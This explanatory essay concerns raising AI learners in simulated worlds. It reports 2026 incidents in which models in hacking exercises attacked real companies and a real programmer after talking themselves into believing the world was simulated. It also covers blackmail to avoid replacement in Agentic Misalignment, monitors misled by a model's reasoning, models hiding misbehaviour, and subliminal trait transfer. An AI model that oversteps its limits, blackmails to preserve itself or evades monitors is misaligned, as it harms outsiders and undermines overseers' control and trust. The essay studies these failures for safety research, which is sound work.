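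But making learners vulnerable raises an ethical problem as they become more complex. A learner whose need is just a number that the program tries to reduce can behave helpfully, but it has nothing at stake in the sense that Man and Damasio had in mind. If the learner feels the need, it does have something at stake, but developers are then deliberately creating a being that can suffer. Christov-Moore and colleagues list ways to make a simulated agent vulnerable, including sensors that wear out, random loss of memories, "toxins" that distort its beliefs and damage to the program that chooses its actions. These settings are reasonable for a simple program but would injure a learner that could feel them.

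At Byrnes's assumed speed, developers could run a thousand years of simulated childhood in one year, and most of the learners would be failed attempts. Simulated playmates and caregivers with needs of their own would add to the number of agents.

The possibility of suffering would also change which experiments are acceptable. A comparison of different upbringings would ideally include a learner raised without care. The Bucharest researchers studied children who were already living in institutions and moved some of them out, but developers who withheld care from a learner that can feel would be causing the deprivation themselves. They would at least have to use the mildest need that let them answer their question, give the learner a way to recover, and have someone who could stop the experiment.

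They would also have to decide what to do with it afterwards. Keeping a copy would give a learner that died another chance, but it would remove the mortality that is supposed to make the learner care. On present evidence, little would be lost, because coupling produced helping in agents that started again after every death. Developers who are unsure whether their learners can suffer therefore have little reason to make death permanent.

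## AI agents that treated real systems as a simulation

A learner learns nothing about harm from lasting damage if it decides that the damage isn't real. In 2026, some AI agents decided this about damage to real companies and people.

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, analysed four incidents in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026). Each began as a capture-the-flag exercise, in which a model has to break into a fictional organisation's computer and find a hidden piece of text. According to the instructions, the model had no internet access, but a configuration error had left a connection open, and during runs of 10 to 34 hours the models got into outsiders' computers. As is usual in such tests, the models ran without the safeguards that block hacking by released models.

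### Signs that the internet was real

In the worst incident, Claude Mythos 5 published a harmful package in a public repository where programmers get software. Fifteen outside systems, probably all run by security companies that check new packages, installed it, and the model then entered one company's live database. Early on, the model had reasoned that the repository's defences against bots looked like the real internet, and that uploading there would be a real attack and not okay. One step later, it was fairly confident that the internet was simulated. When the security companies' scanners installed its package, it took them for scripted characters.

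The model could recognise the evidence that the systems were real. Anthropic's researchers showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 each piece of output from the incident separately, without what came before it, and the copies judged 79% of the pieces to come from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly said so about only 1%.

The agent's answers also changed as it went on. The researchers paused the record at many points and asked whether its actions might affect real systems. Just after it settled on its plan, up to 88% of its answers acknowledged that they might. By the time it published the package, almost none did, although the evidence had not weakened. In one exchange, it put the chance that its target was real at 5%. When the researchers asked why it was going ahead, it lowered the figure to 1–2%. Even a 1% chance is a good reason to stop if the possible harm is more than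 a hundred times as bad as failing an exercise.

When its target machine shut down, an unreleased research model ran a series of tests to find out whether it was in a simulation, and concluded that it was inside a sealed replica of the entire internet. Fresh copies of the model judged that 66% of the evidence from this period pointed to the real internet, but the model itself had read only 31% of it that way. The model broke into a stranger's system and stopped when it recognised the name of a real company. The researchers replayed that moment many times, and the model backed off within ten steps in only 5.5% of the replays.

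The other two models made a different mistake, about what they were allowed to touch. Claude Opus 4.7 found a real company with almost the same name as its fictional target and described it as real. It assumed that the company was part of the exercise, downloaded its users' data and deleted an account. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 also never called its surroundings simulated, but it treated outsiders' machines as part of the exercise. It had accidentally cut off its own target and tried eight times to quit, but the command for quitting didn't work. A learner could make the same mistake in a world it knew to be real.

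### Why Anthropic judged the conduct misaligned

In July 2026 Anthropic reported the first three incidents after reviewing 141,006 test runs. It considered them closer to operational failures because the models had described their targets as part of a simulation. In September it withdrew that explanation. It had found no concealment, no goals beyond the exercise and no coordination between models, but it did find recklessness and biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way lets it continue. It seems fair to judge the models by the same standard as a person, who can be negligent without hiding anything.

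If Mythos 5 had made an honest mistake, better evidence should have changed what it did. Anthropic tested this by editing the record just before the model committed to its plan, then letting it continue. With stronger signs that the internet was real, the model said the target might be real in 88% of runs, up from about 11%, but it still went ahead in about 45% of runs, as before. When a line stated outright that the host was live on the public internet, the model no longer uploaded the package by the original route, but in 22% of runs it looked for a simulated way to upload it.

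A reminder to leave other systems alone also worked, but not for long. The model stopped 90% of the time when the reminder was the last thing it had read, but only 40% of the time once it had taken three more turns.

More proof that the company was real made almost no difference to Opus 4.7's behavior, but a notice forbidding access cut the share of runs in which it accessed the company's site from 69% to 23%. In most of those runs, it only read data.

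The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, had a separate incident with Mythos 5 in July. The model tried to slip harmful code into a project run by a real programmer, whom it called a "persona", and created fake accounts to pressure him. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) gave the model up to 16 pieces of evidence that the man was real and was not part of the exercise. After about four, it usually said, when asked, that the attack would harm a real person, but it kept attacking in every run, even with all 16. When the researchers added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

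The researchers also listed 15 bad arguments that models gave for thinking the programmer was simulated. In 17% of its answers, Mythos 5 argued that a responsible exercise would never send anyone to attack a stranger, so the programmer could not be a stranger. It correctly judged that attacking him would be wrong, but took this as evidence that he didn't exist. A learner with excellent moral knowledge could make the same argument about anyone it was about to hurt.

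Such reasoning can persuade observers too. Anthropic found that one of its monitors, a model that reads another model's reasoning and actions, would have flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions in the repository incident, but flagged about half with the reasoning removed. This is a problem for Cannell's plan to have panels read the thoughts of agents in a simbox, his closed simulated world, because those thoughts would include the agents' excuses.

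### Belief about reality and conduct

Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (2025) had found the opposite pattern a year earlier. In its scenario, an AI that handles email at a fictional company learns that an executive is having an affair and plans to replace the AI that afternoon. Anthropic designed the scenario so that blackmail seemed to be the only way to prevent the replacement. The researchers told Claude Opus 4 to consider first whether it was in a test or a real deployment, and ran the scenario 500 times.

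| What the model said | Share of runs | Blackmail rate |
|---|---|---|
| Real deployment | 21.4% | 55.1% |
| Test | 64.8% | 6.5% |
| Gave no verdict | 13.8% | not reported |

The comparison doesn't prove that the belief caused the behaviour, because the researchers sorted the runs by what the model happened to say. A model's stated reasoning may also differ from what produced its choice. But the comparison suggests that tests can make a model look better than it is.

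The cybersecurity tests suggest that they can also make a model look worse. When Anthropic recreated the incidents in simulation, Mythos 5 did severe harm in 82% of runs. In about three-quarters of those runs, it treated the whole environment as simulated. In the rest, it accepted that the computers were real but said the people were bots or actors. It never did severe harm while stating that both the computers and the people were real. The newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did severe harm in about a third of runs, and only when they had said, correctly in this case, that the environment was fake.

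The belief that one is in a test combines two thoughts, that somebody is watching and that nobody can be hurt. They push in opposite directions. Suppose that a harmful act would gain a learner g. It minds hurting a real person by an amount h, and it minds a bad verdict from its makers by an amount s. It puts the probability of being in a watched test with no real people at t, and otherwise expects to be among real people with nobody watching. The act then costs it

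(1 − t) · h + t · s,

and it goes ahead if g is larger. A higher t makes the act more costly if s is greater than h, and less costly if h is greater than s. The figures below are invented, with g = 4.

| Learner | Cost if it thinks it is among people (t = 0.1) | Cost if it thinks it is in a test (t = 0.9) |
|---|---|---|
| Minds the verdict more (h = 2, s = 10) | 2.8, so it does harm | 9.2, so it refrains |
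| Minds the harm more (h = 10, s = 2) | 9.2, so it refrains | 2.8, so it does harm |

A developer who saw only the test would release the wrong learner. The learner that cares about avoiding harm is safer around people, as long as it knows when it is around them. Mythos 5 doesn't fit either row well, since it often continued despite having good reason to think the people were real.

A model's response to a suspected test also depends on what it takes the test to measure. In *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal*, Zhuang and Aranguri (2026) gave the openly available model Qwen3-32B 55 harmful requests 500 times each and read its reasoning. The model refused 34.7% of the time when its reasoning didn't mention a test, 42.6% when it took the user to be testing its abilities, and 79.8% when it took the user to be testing its limits. A capture-the-flag exercise most obviously measures whether the model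 gets the flag, so a model trying to do well has a reason to attack.

Other recent evidence is mixed. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) describes an experiment by Abdelnabi and Salem in which raising or lowering models' awareness of being tested changed their safety behaviour, but the size and direction of the change varied by model. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) cites one study in which stated awareness had little causal effect on open models, and another in which it made Kimi K2.5 refuse more often. It also reports that models trained on documents about how tests are designed scored as safer even though they never mentioned a test. Developers therefore can't rule out an effect on a learner's behaviour because it never mentions being in a simulation.

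These effects make it hard to tell whether newer models have improved. In 100 simulated exercises, Järviniemi and colleagues found that Mythos 5 tried to deliver harmful code to an outsider in 60% of runs, while the later Claude Opus 5.5 never did. But the later Claude models suspected much more often that the exercise was a test of their alignment. The researchers warn that models may behave better than usual when they recognise such a test, and worse when they merely think their surroundings are simulated.

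GPT-6 Astra shows the second problem. It attacked outsiders in about a third of the simulated exercises, and in 89% of runs it correctly said that the results it was getting were fabricated. In a separate report, *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks*, Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues (2026) note that the model sometimes saw flaws that weren't there, such as when it miscounted a 64-character code as having 63 characters and judged it suspect. The model often said it should treat effects as real regardless of its suspicions, but sometimes attacked anyway.

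### Imagined and real choices in people

People also act differently when they know a moral choice is imaginary. In *What We Say and What We Do*, FeldmanHall and colleagues (2012) offered participants up to £20 over 20 rounds. The more money they kept, the more painful the electric shocks another person received. When people only imagined the choice, 64% said they would never let someone be shocked for money. When the money was real and the shocks seemed real, only 4% refused to let the other person be shocked. These participants believed they were watching the victim live, but the researchers had filmed the shocks in advance. In a second study, giving people more details about the imaginary situation brought their answers closer to what others had actually done.

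In *Of Mice, Men, and Trolleys*, Bostyn, Sevenhant and Roets (2018) tested a choice with no money at stake. They showed 192 people a cage of five mice and a cage with one. A machine was about to give the five a painful shock, but pressing a button would send the shock to the single mouse instead. Of these people, 84% pressed the button, compared with 66% of 83 people who only read about the choice. No mouse received a shock. The participants' answers to a set of standard imaginary dilemmas did not predict who would press the button.

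People don't consistently behave better or worse when a choice is real than when it is imagined. In FeldmanHall's experiment, reality gave people a stronger reason not to cause pain, but it also gave them actual money, and for most of them the money mattered more. Mythos 5's choice was less balanced, because success in the exercise counted whether or not the internet was real, while the harm counted only if it was. A learner in a simulated world would face the same imbalance if its rewards were real to it but its victims were not.

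Both experiments also suggest that developers shouldn't rely on asking a learner what it would do. Järviniemi and colleagues found the same gap between answers and behavior in six of seven models, which often attacked in situations where, when asked, they said an attack would harm real people.

### Telling the learner

The models in these incidents learned from text and then from practice tasks, with no simulated childhood and nobody acting as their parents. In the exercises, they were asked to break into computers. The incidents are therefore evidence about a simulated upbringing only by analogy.

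Some of that practice was close to a simulated upbringing, though, because many of the tasks used mock websites and computers. Anthropic found that in about one in 4,000 of Mythos 5's training episodes, the model did something reckless or dishonest and excused it because the setting was simulated. In one, it paid for a ticket with a colleague's credit card, reasoning that this was a sandbox anyway. This behavior became less common during training, and Anthropic couldn't find a single cause for the model's biased reasoning. But it suspects that so much practice in simulations may lead models to assume they are in one whenever they are unsure. A learner whose entire childhood was simulated would have even more reason to assume this.

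If developers tell the learner that its world is simulated, it may conclude that harm there doesn't count. It could then practice cruelty for thousands of hours and form habits that it carries into settings where people do get hurt. If developers don't tell it, its caregivers deceive it throughout its childhood, even while teaching it to be honest. When it finds out, it might reasonably reconsider what it learned about trust, even if it still accepts the arithmetic it was taught.

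The discovery would also make it harder for the learner to believe that the real world is real. Suppose that what a learner observes is nine times as likely in a real world as in a simulated one. A learner that started out thinking there was a 1% chance it was in a simulation would lower that to about 0.1%. One that had just learned that its whole childhood was simulated might start at 90%, and the same observations would lower that only to 50%. It would enter our world thinking there was an even chance that everyone it met was simulated.

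The simulation would be hard to keep secret in any case. Developers can make ordinary situations convincing. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026), GPT-5.2 showed signs of test awareness in simulated conversations at rates within 2.6 times those in real traffic, and far more often in handcrafted tests. But *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) points out that a high-stakes task may itself reveal that it is a test, because nobody yet trusts models with such tasks. A learner that had read the internet might accept years of simulated village life, then become suspicious when offered absolute power.

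One good reply to the dilemma is that a simulated world need not have simulated victims. If the learner's playmates are other learners, each with its own memories and projects, a theft can harm one of them even though they all know that the village is software. Developers could then tell the truth about the world without implying that harm in it doesn't count. A learner that found out late that its world was simulated would at least discover that its friends were as real as it was. Mythos 5 would still have had an excuse, since it sometimes accepted that the computers were real but denied that the people were. If the playmates can really be hurt, there is also again the question of what developers owe them.

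Developers could also teach the learner to act as if effects are real whenever it isn't sure. GPT-6 Astra could state this rule but didn't reliably follow it, so the learner would have to practise following it when doing so has drawbacks. Anthropic has tried something similar, using tasks that a legitimate obstacle makes impossible and rewarding the model only if it accepts failure. It trained two versions from the same point halfway through Mythos 5's training, giving one more of these and other alignment tasks. That version averaged about 2.8 for biased reasoning on a scale from 1 (best) to 10, compared with about 4.1 for the released Mythos 5. Those scores come from simulated tests, and a model may behave differently when it suspects it is in a simulation.

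Honest labels would also help, because a plain statement that a host was real stopped Mythos 5 from uploading the package by its original route. But a learner that had always been able to trust its developers would be especially vulnerable to their mistakes. Whoever wrote the instructions in the four incidents told the models there was no internet, and presumably believed it.

The most promising reply may be to give the learner gradually increasing contact with the real world. It could spend most of its time among simulated people but have some real responsibilities from early on, such as answering a volunteer's letters and later keeping her calendar. The developers would tell it that some of the people it dealt with were real, without saying which. If 5% were real, and hurting a real person mattered 100 times as much to the learner as what it stood to gain, the harm from hurting someone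 at random would outweigh the gain five to one on average. The learner would then have a reason to be careful with everyone, without having to believe anything false.

This works only if the learner can't tell real people from simulated ones. In the customer-service tests, real people sent very short messages far more often than GPT-4o did when it played a customer. A learner could notice that within a day and be considerate only to people who write short messages.

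## A mathematical model of rewards in a sandbox and among people

A simulated world can also mislead a learner by rewarding the wrong mix of behaviour, even if the learner never wonders whether the world is real. Suppose simulated caregivers approve 95% of the time when the learner breaks a small rule to finish a chore, while real people would approve only 80%. *Alignment by Socialization* (Brennan, Lo and Zhao, 2026) develops a model that can quantify the harm from that difference.

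In the model, an agent must choose between finishing a task and following a rule. For example, an assistant asked to share a document can send it or withhold it. Many copies of the assistant face the same request at once. People then reward one of the two actions, the same one for every copy. Each copy that took the rewarded action produces a fixed number of new copies, and the others produce none. The researchers call the whole family of copies a lineage and ask which lineages grow fastest.

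Suppose people reward the task in 80% of generations. A single copy does best by always choosing the task, because it then earns the reward 80% of the time. But if every copy does this, the lineage dies out the first time people reward the rule instead. It has to divide its copies between the two actions. If a share f of them choose the task, people reward the task with probability p, and each successful copy produces m new ones, the average logarithmic growth per generation is

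log m + p log f + (1 − p) log(1 − f).

The lineage grows fastest in the long run when f = p, which here means that 80% of its copies choose the task. Each copy then earns the reward only 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68% of the time. With m = 2, the lineage grows by 60% when people reward the task and shrinks by 60% when they reward the rule. Its long-run growth is about 21% per generation. A lineage that split its copies evenly would never grow.

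Any other division loses growth compared with the best one. The loss is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how badly one set of probabilities stands in for another:

D(p‖f) = p log(p/f) + (1 − p) log((1 − p)/(1 − f)).

For each action, this measure divides the rate at which people reward it by the rate at which the lineage chooses it and takes the logarithm. It then averages the two logarithms, weighted by people's rates. The result is zero only if the lineage's rates match people's, and its unit is the nat if the logarithms are natural. A lineage that loses 0.01 nats per generation shrinks by about 1% per generation relative to the best lineage. If the two start at the same size, it is about 37% as large as the best one after 100 generations.

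### The cost of an unfaithful upbringing

The same formula can measure the infidelity of a simulated world. If a learner adopts exactly the reward rates it grew up with, f is the rate in the simulation and p is the rate among people. The three learners below are illustrations that do not come from the paper, and all of them end up among people who reward the task 80% of the time.

| Task rewarded during upbringing | Loss among people (nats per generation) | Result |
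|---|---|---|
| 95% of the time | 0.14 | Halves every 5 generations, relative to the best lineage |
| 70% of the time | 0.026 | Halves every 27 generations, relative to the best lineage |
| Always | Infinite | Dies out, after 5 generations on average |

The direction of the error matters as well as its size. Rewarding the task 65% of the time is as far from 80% as rewarding it 95% of the time, but the loss is only 0.054 nats. The loss is larger at 95% because the learner has too few copies ready for the less common reaction. By this measure, a simulation does more damage by understating how often a rare reaction occurs than by overstating it by the same amount. The worst error is to leave the reaction out, as in the simulation where customers never lost patience.

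The last row applies only to a learner that always chooses the task. The learner that Brennan and colleagues study never becomes completely certain. After 1,000 encounters in which only the task was rewarded, it would choose the task 99.9% of the time and lose about 0.88 nats per generation. The model assumes a lineage so large that some copies always follow the rule. With only 100 copies, there would be a 90% chance that none of them followed it when it mattered, in which case the lineage would die out anyway.

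### Three ways to settle a conflict

The researchers compare three kinds of agent in an invented world with 144 situations. The stakes of the task and of the rule each range from 0.25 to 3. When the stakes of the rule are below 2, people sometimes reward the task and sometimes the rule. In the 60 situations where they are 2 or more, people never reward the task.

An agent that always chooses the task lasts 1.6 generations on average.

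A second agent weighs the stakes with weights that its designer has fixed in advance. If t is the stake in the task and c the stake in the rule, it chooses the task with probability

1 / (1 + e^−(2.18t − 2.98c)),

where 2.18 and 2.98 are the weights that lose the least growth in this world. Take a rule with a stake of 2.5, which people never want the agent to break. The agent breaks it 0.5% of the time when the task is worth 1, 29% of the time when the task is worth 3, and almost always when it is worth 6. A sufficiently urgent request therefore buys the document. The designer could prevent this by giving the task's stakes no weight, but the agent would then refuse too many harmless requests, and its loss would rise from 0.074 nats to 0.32.

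The third agent learns from experience by counting. If it has met a situation n times and people rewarded the task in k of them, it chooses the task with probability

(α + k) / (α + β + n).

The numbers α and β represent the counting agent's starting belief. When both are 1, it initially breaks the rule 50% of the time. After 139 encounters in which people never rewarded the task, it breaks the rule 0.7% of the time (1/141), however valuable the task is. Brennan and colleagues call this process socialization when people supply the rewards. Their counting agent began to outperform the one with fixed weights after about nine encounters per situation, and after 139 its loss was 0.005 nats.

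The counting agent still broke the rule more often than its rival in 20 of the 60 strict situations. In situations it has never met, it also goes back to 50%. It could instead use what it learned in similar situations, but it would first have to recognise which ones are similar, as a learner leaving a simulated world would have to do constantly.

### When later training undoes an upbringing

Developers may go on training a learner after its upbringing, often with an automatic scorer that checks only whether it finished the task, as in the hacking exercises of 2026. Suppose people never rewarded the task in a certain situation, and the learner met that situation h times among them. It then meets it n times in a sandbox that always rewards the task. With α and β at 1, the chance that it breaks the rule is

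(1 + n) / (2 + h + n).

| Memory | Encounters among people | Sandbox encounters until half the copies break the rule | Sandbox encounters until a first violation is likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps everything | 10 | 10 | 4 |
| Keeps everything | 100 | 100 | 12 |
| Keeps everything | 1,000 | 1,000 | 37 |
| Fades | 10 | 5 | 3 |
| Fades | Unlimited | 7 | 5 |

The last column assumes that someone checks one copy at each encounter. A hundred times as much upbringing delays the reversal a hundredfold but the first violation less than tenfold. The chance of a violation starts near 1/h and rises by about that amount with each encounter. Over n encounters the risks add up to roughly n²/2h, so the number of encounters before the first violation grows with the square root of h. If someone checked 100 copies at once, the first violation would come at about the fourth sandbox encounter, even after an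 upbringing of 1,000 encounters.

The learner whose memory fades moves a tenth of the way towards whatever it has just seen people or the scorer reward. No amount of upbringing protects it for more than seven encounters, but it can keep up when people change their minds.

If a learner instead has 100 task-only encounters before its upbringing, it starts out breaking the rule 99% of the time and needs about 100 encounters with people before most of its copies observe the rule. Language models might start in a similar position, because they would have had a great deal of other training before a simulated childhood.

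Brennan and colleagues checked these results with small neural networks (two layers of 32 units). Some networks learned to predict which action people would reward. Others learned through REINFORCE, a basic form of reinforcement learning that makes an action more likely after it earns a reward. Some trained only on the newest observation, while others also replayed their whole history.

Replay greatly reduced rule-breaking. After an upbringing of 139 encounters per situation and 21 more in the sandbox, the predicting network with replay broke the strict rules 12% of the time, close to the counting agent's 13%. Without replay, the same kind of network broke them more than 97% of the time after only 3.5 sandbox encounters, and a much longer upbringing made no difference. A developer could imitate replay in a language model by mixing records of its upbringing into all later training. The researchers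 propose an experiment on a language model but have not run it.

The REINFORCE network with replay almost always kept the strict rules, even after the sandbox. It was still one of the worst learners by the researchers' measure, with a loss of 1.1 nats, because it always chose the more popular action in situations where people disagreed. A developer who cared mainly about strict rules might prefer it, but when the task was worth twice as much as anything in its upbringing, it broke a strict rule 69% of the time, compared with 9% for the predicting network with replay. Labelling the strict situations made a predicting network without replay do worse in this test. It broke the rule 43% of the time with the label and 8% without it.

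### Rules that experience cannot change

Some rules may be too important to leave to experience. A developer could give the counting agent a larger β, as if it had already seen people reward the rule many times. As β grows without limit, the rule becomes a prohibition that no experience can change. The table shows what happens over 139 encounters with one situation.

| Imagined cases in favour of the rule (β) | Violations, if people never reward the act | Chance that 100 copies survive, if people never reward the act and one violation ends the deployment | Chance that 100 copies survive, if people reward the act 5% of the time |
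|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.5 | Under 0.01% | 92% |
| 100 | 0.87 | Under 0.01% | 31% |
| 10,000 | 0.014 | 25% | 0.1% |
| Prohibition | 0 | 100% | 0.1% |

The last column shows the original arrangement, in which copies survive only by taking the rewarded action. A prohibition is the only safe choice if the developer is right and a single violation would be disastrous, but if the developer is wrong, a prohibition is as fatal as a very strong belief.

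The penalty for a mistaken prohibition is so large because the model destroys every copy that refuses a legitimate request. People are usually more forgiving, and the researchers show that this changes the result. If a copy that wrongly refuses loses only half its offspring, while one that breaks a rule still loses all of them, the lineage grows fastest by never performing the act until people reward the act more than half the time. A learner can treat the rule as absolute while the evidence supports it and still revise it later. After 100 encounters among people, such a learner would get through at least 100 sandbox encounters before its first violation, whereas the ordinary counting agent would probably break the rule within 12. Simulated caregivers who were patient with refusals and strict about violations might therefore give a learner more durable habits than caregivers who punished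 both equally.

### Copies, training and approval

The advice to match people's rates assumes that all the copies share one fate. If they shared it only half the time and each faced a separate judge otherwise, the best rate in the first example would be 88% instead of 80%. If every copy always had its own judge, the lineage would grow fastest by always choosing the task, even though people object a fifth of the time. Assistants that serve millions of different users are often closer to this last case.

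Matching is also a poor standard of conduct when situations differ in ways the learner has missed. If people approve of sending a document four times out of five, the fifth document is probably different in some way. An assistant that sent a random 80% of documents would satisfy the formula but still leak some that people wanted withheld.

Developers train language models with gradient training, which makes small changes to the numbers inside a single network, not by copying successful models and deleting the rest. The paper proves that selection among many unchanging lineages can produce the same average behaviour as the counting agent, but its own REINFORCE networks had the same information and learned to behave differently. The figures for depth and memory are therefore predictions to test on language models, not estimates of how long a particular model's upbringing will last.

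The rate p measures what people reward, which can differ from what they value or ought to value, as the preference for flattery in *PRISM-X* suggests. Brennan and colleagues acknowledge that a badly designed environment can teach an agent bad behaviour as effectively as a good one can teach it to behave well. They also assume that the agent cannot influence or deceive its judges, or ask a question before choosing.

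### Whether a childhood lasts

The counting agent remembers everything, which gives the effects of its upbringing the best chance of lasting. Byrnes expects a brainlike AI to keep learning throughout its life, and he suggests that developers mostly ignore its childhood environment at first. Such an AI would eventually settle into whatever suited its innate drives in the real world.

In *Heritability, Behaviorism, and Within-Lifetime RL* (2023), Byrnes contrasts two accounts of how people develop. In one, children form habits and stay stuck with them. In the other, they learn what works for them around their parents, then among friends, and later as adults. Byrnes thinks the second account is mostly right, although regional accents and some childhood phobias do last. He points out that whole populations can drop what they grew up with, as when most Americans changed their minds about gay marriage.

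His main evidence comes from studies of twins and adopted children, which he reviews in *Heritability* (2025). Identical twins share nearly all their genes and fraternal twins about half of the genes that vary between people. In the simplest analysis, the share of the differences between people that comes from growing up in the same family is

C = 2 · r_fraternal − r_identical,

where r is the correlation between twins. If identical twins have a correlation of 0.5 on a personality test and fraternal twins 0.25, C is zero. Byrnes reports that studies of adults in rich countries usually come out near this. Genes account for about half of the variation and the shared family home for almost none. The rest comes from luck, errors of measurement and experiences that siblings don't share. Interactions between genes can make C look too small, so he puts more trust in adoption studies, which often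 find little effect of the home too.

Moore and Shenk (2016), in *The heritability fallacy*, object that heritability does not measure how much genes or the environment contribute to how a trait develops. If every family fed its children equally well, food would explain none of the differences in height, but children would still need it to grow. Byrnes accepts a similar limit. The studies mostly compare ordinary middle-class homes, and he expects extreme neglect to have lasting effects, as it did for the Bucharest children. A childhood among programs would be even further outside the range the studies cover.

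An ordinary home has substantial, lasting effects on a person's religion, political party and years of education. Parents can also introduce a child to things it would never have discovered otherwise. For example, about one American in 100,000 lives in Churubusco, Indiana, but people who grew up there are much more likely to live there as adults, if only because they know the place exists. But Byrnes argues that by adulthood everyone has tried dishonesty and found out whether it suits them, so nobody needs to be introduced to it. On this account, upbringing has the least influence on basic matters such as honesty, which AI developers most want it to determine.

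Parents are also at a disadvantage because they can't reward thoughts. A child may enjoy a defiant thought 3,000 times a day, by Byrnes's rough figure, while the parents praise the child a few times. Developers can read some of a model's reasoning and could reward or punish it directly. But Brennan and colleagues cite an experiment in which models learned to hide misbehaviour when under strong pressure not to show it in their reasoning.

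Byrnes's argument gives more reason to expect good conduct than the counting model does. The counting agent has no drives of its own, so it adapts to whatever the current scorer rewards. A learner with something like human sympathy would bring that drive into the sandbox, so hurting someone would still feel bad even when the scorer approved. The learner might stay kind even after its childhood habits had faded.

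He also gives reasons why an AI's childhood might matter more than a person's. People have decades to try other ways of living. An AI might do something irreversible soon after entering the real world, while it still has the values it grew up with. It could also protect those values from change. In *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* (2025), Byrnes compares this to his own decision never to smoke, because he doesn't want to start craving cigarettes. An AI could avoid experiences that might change what it wants, or edit its own code so that it doesn't learn from them. This would preserve the effects of a good upbringing, but also make a simulated parent's mistakes permanent.

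Human compassion may have more selective protection. Byrnes thinks the brain updates its sense of other people's feelings mainly when people are present, and keeps using it when they are absent. This would explain why most people don't gradually stop caring about strangers they never see. If developers could build a learner whose concern for others stopped updating during task-only training, the 100 sandbox encounters that reverse the counting agent would leave that concern intact. The learner would need to detect when it was among people. If its detector responded to simulated caregivers, they could shape the learner's concern for others, including in ways that real parents would not. Otherwise, that concern would begin to develop only when the learner met real people.

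## Using unaligned models to raise new ones

The more a simulated caregiver can shape what a learner cares about, the more its own values matter. The most capable simulated caregivers are language models, and nobody knows how to guarantee a language model's values. A developer who did know could build a good AI directly and wouldn't need to raise one. The circularity problem is that a caregiver model needs good values to teach them, but producing a model with good values is what raising an AI is meant to achieve.

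The argument has five premises:

1. The caregiver is a model whose values may be bad in ways its developers don't know about.
2. Its bad values affect what it says and does, in a form the learner can pick up.
3. The learner gets its values from what the caregiver says and does.
4. A learner can't end up with better values than the ones its caregiver taught it.
5. Developers can't find the bad values in the caregiver's output and remove them.

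If all five are true, the learner may grow up with bad values that its developers don't know about, and it may then raise the next learner.

An unaligned caregiver may teach bad values openly, for example by praising a child for a convenient lie, and anyone who read the conversation could notice. Or it may pass on a trait that no one could detect by reading the conversation.

### A society of raters

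Liu, Yang and colleagues (2023) made an early attempt to teach a model values through simulated social interaction in *Training Socially Aligned Language Models on Simulated Social Interactions*. They objected that language models learn in isolation, whereas people learn norms from how others react to them. They built three simulated societies of 100 agents each, using a different OpenAI model for each society.

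An agent received one of 9,662 contentious questions, such as how to steal from a cash register without getting caught. It drafted an answer that was consistent with its earlier answers to similar questions. Some of its neighbours then gave the draft two ratings from 1 to 7, one for how well it matched "shared social values" and one for how much they would like to keep talking to its author, and explained their ratings. The agent revised its answer and stored the new version. GPT-3.5, acting as an observer, rated the answers before and after revision.

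The learner, a model called Alpaca with 7 billion parameters, never lived in this society. It trained on 169,000 examples from the record. It learned to prefer high-rated answers to low-rated ones, to explain what was wrong with an answer, and to turn a bad answer into a better one. When it compared several answers to one question, its training minimised

L_best + λ · Σ max(L_best − Lᵢ + (r_best − rᵢ) · M, 0).

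L is small for an answer the learner finds likely, r is the answer's rating, and λ and M are constants. The sum covers every answer except the highest-rated one. An answer rated 2 has to become much less likely than one rated 7, and an answer rated 6 only slightly less likely. Premise 3 is true of this learner by design, because the formula would push it away from honesty if the raters gave 7 to a flattering answer and 3 to an honest one.

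The training worked well by the team's measures. People rated the learner's answers to a set of difficult questions 5.49 out of 10 before the training and 7.35 after it. When the researchers attached a bad answer to each question to mislead the model, it scored 2.52 before the training and 8.23 after it. ChatGPT scored 7.72 without the bad answers and 8.43 with them.

The neighbours mattered more on a test of toxic language than on the ordinary questions. Liu and colleagues also trained a learner on data from a single agent. It scored 7.22 on the ordinary questions, achieving 93% of the improvement, but achieved only 29% of the improvement on the toxic language test.

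The values came from OpenAI's models and from a short instruction to the neighbours that defined a good answer as harmless, unbiased, honest and helpful. The human judges used almost the same list, so their scores can't show whether the raters' values differ from people's on anything outside it. Liu and colleagues warn that simulations of this kind may mostly reflect mainstream judgements. Their method can copy values from one model to another, but only if the first model already has them.

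In Pang's *Self-Alignment of Large Language Models via Monopolylogue-Based Social Scene Simulation* (2024), one model plays every character in a scene about a user's request and then trains on the results.

*Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) replaces the neighbours' opinions with written principles. A model trained only to be helpful answers harmful requests, criticises each answer against one of about ten principles, and rewrites it. Developers train a model on the rewritten answers. A model then compares pairs of answers according to the principles, and its choices become the reward for further training. People labelled answers for helpfulness but not for harm, yet crowdworkers judged the resulting assistant less harmful, at a given level of helpfulness, than one trained on human labels for both. The principles come from people, but a model has to interpret them, and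 Bai and colleagues acknowledge that AI supervision can replace human supervision only if the supervisor "remains aligned" with its developers' goals.

Using existing models to help train new ones is now ordinary practice. In January 2026 Anthropic published a constitution for Claude that is much longer than its previous one and explains the reasons for its principles. Claude uses it to write training conversations and rank possible answers, and Anthropic can train later versions of Claude on the results. The company cautions readers that its models don't always behave as it intends.

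### Traits hidden in numbers

Researchers have produced the hidden version in experiments. In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) told a language model that it loved owls and had it continue lists of numbers, such as 285, 574, 384. They discarded every output that was not a plain list in the right format, then fine-tuned a fresh copy of the original model on the rest. When asked for its favourite animal, the copy was much more likely than before to say owls, though it had never seen the instruction and had been fine-tuned only on numbers.

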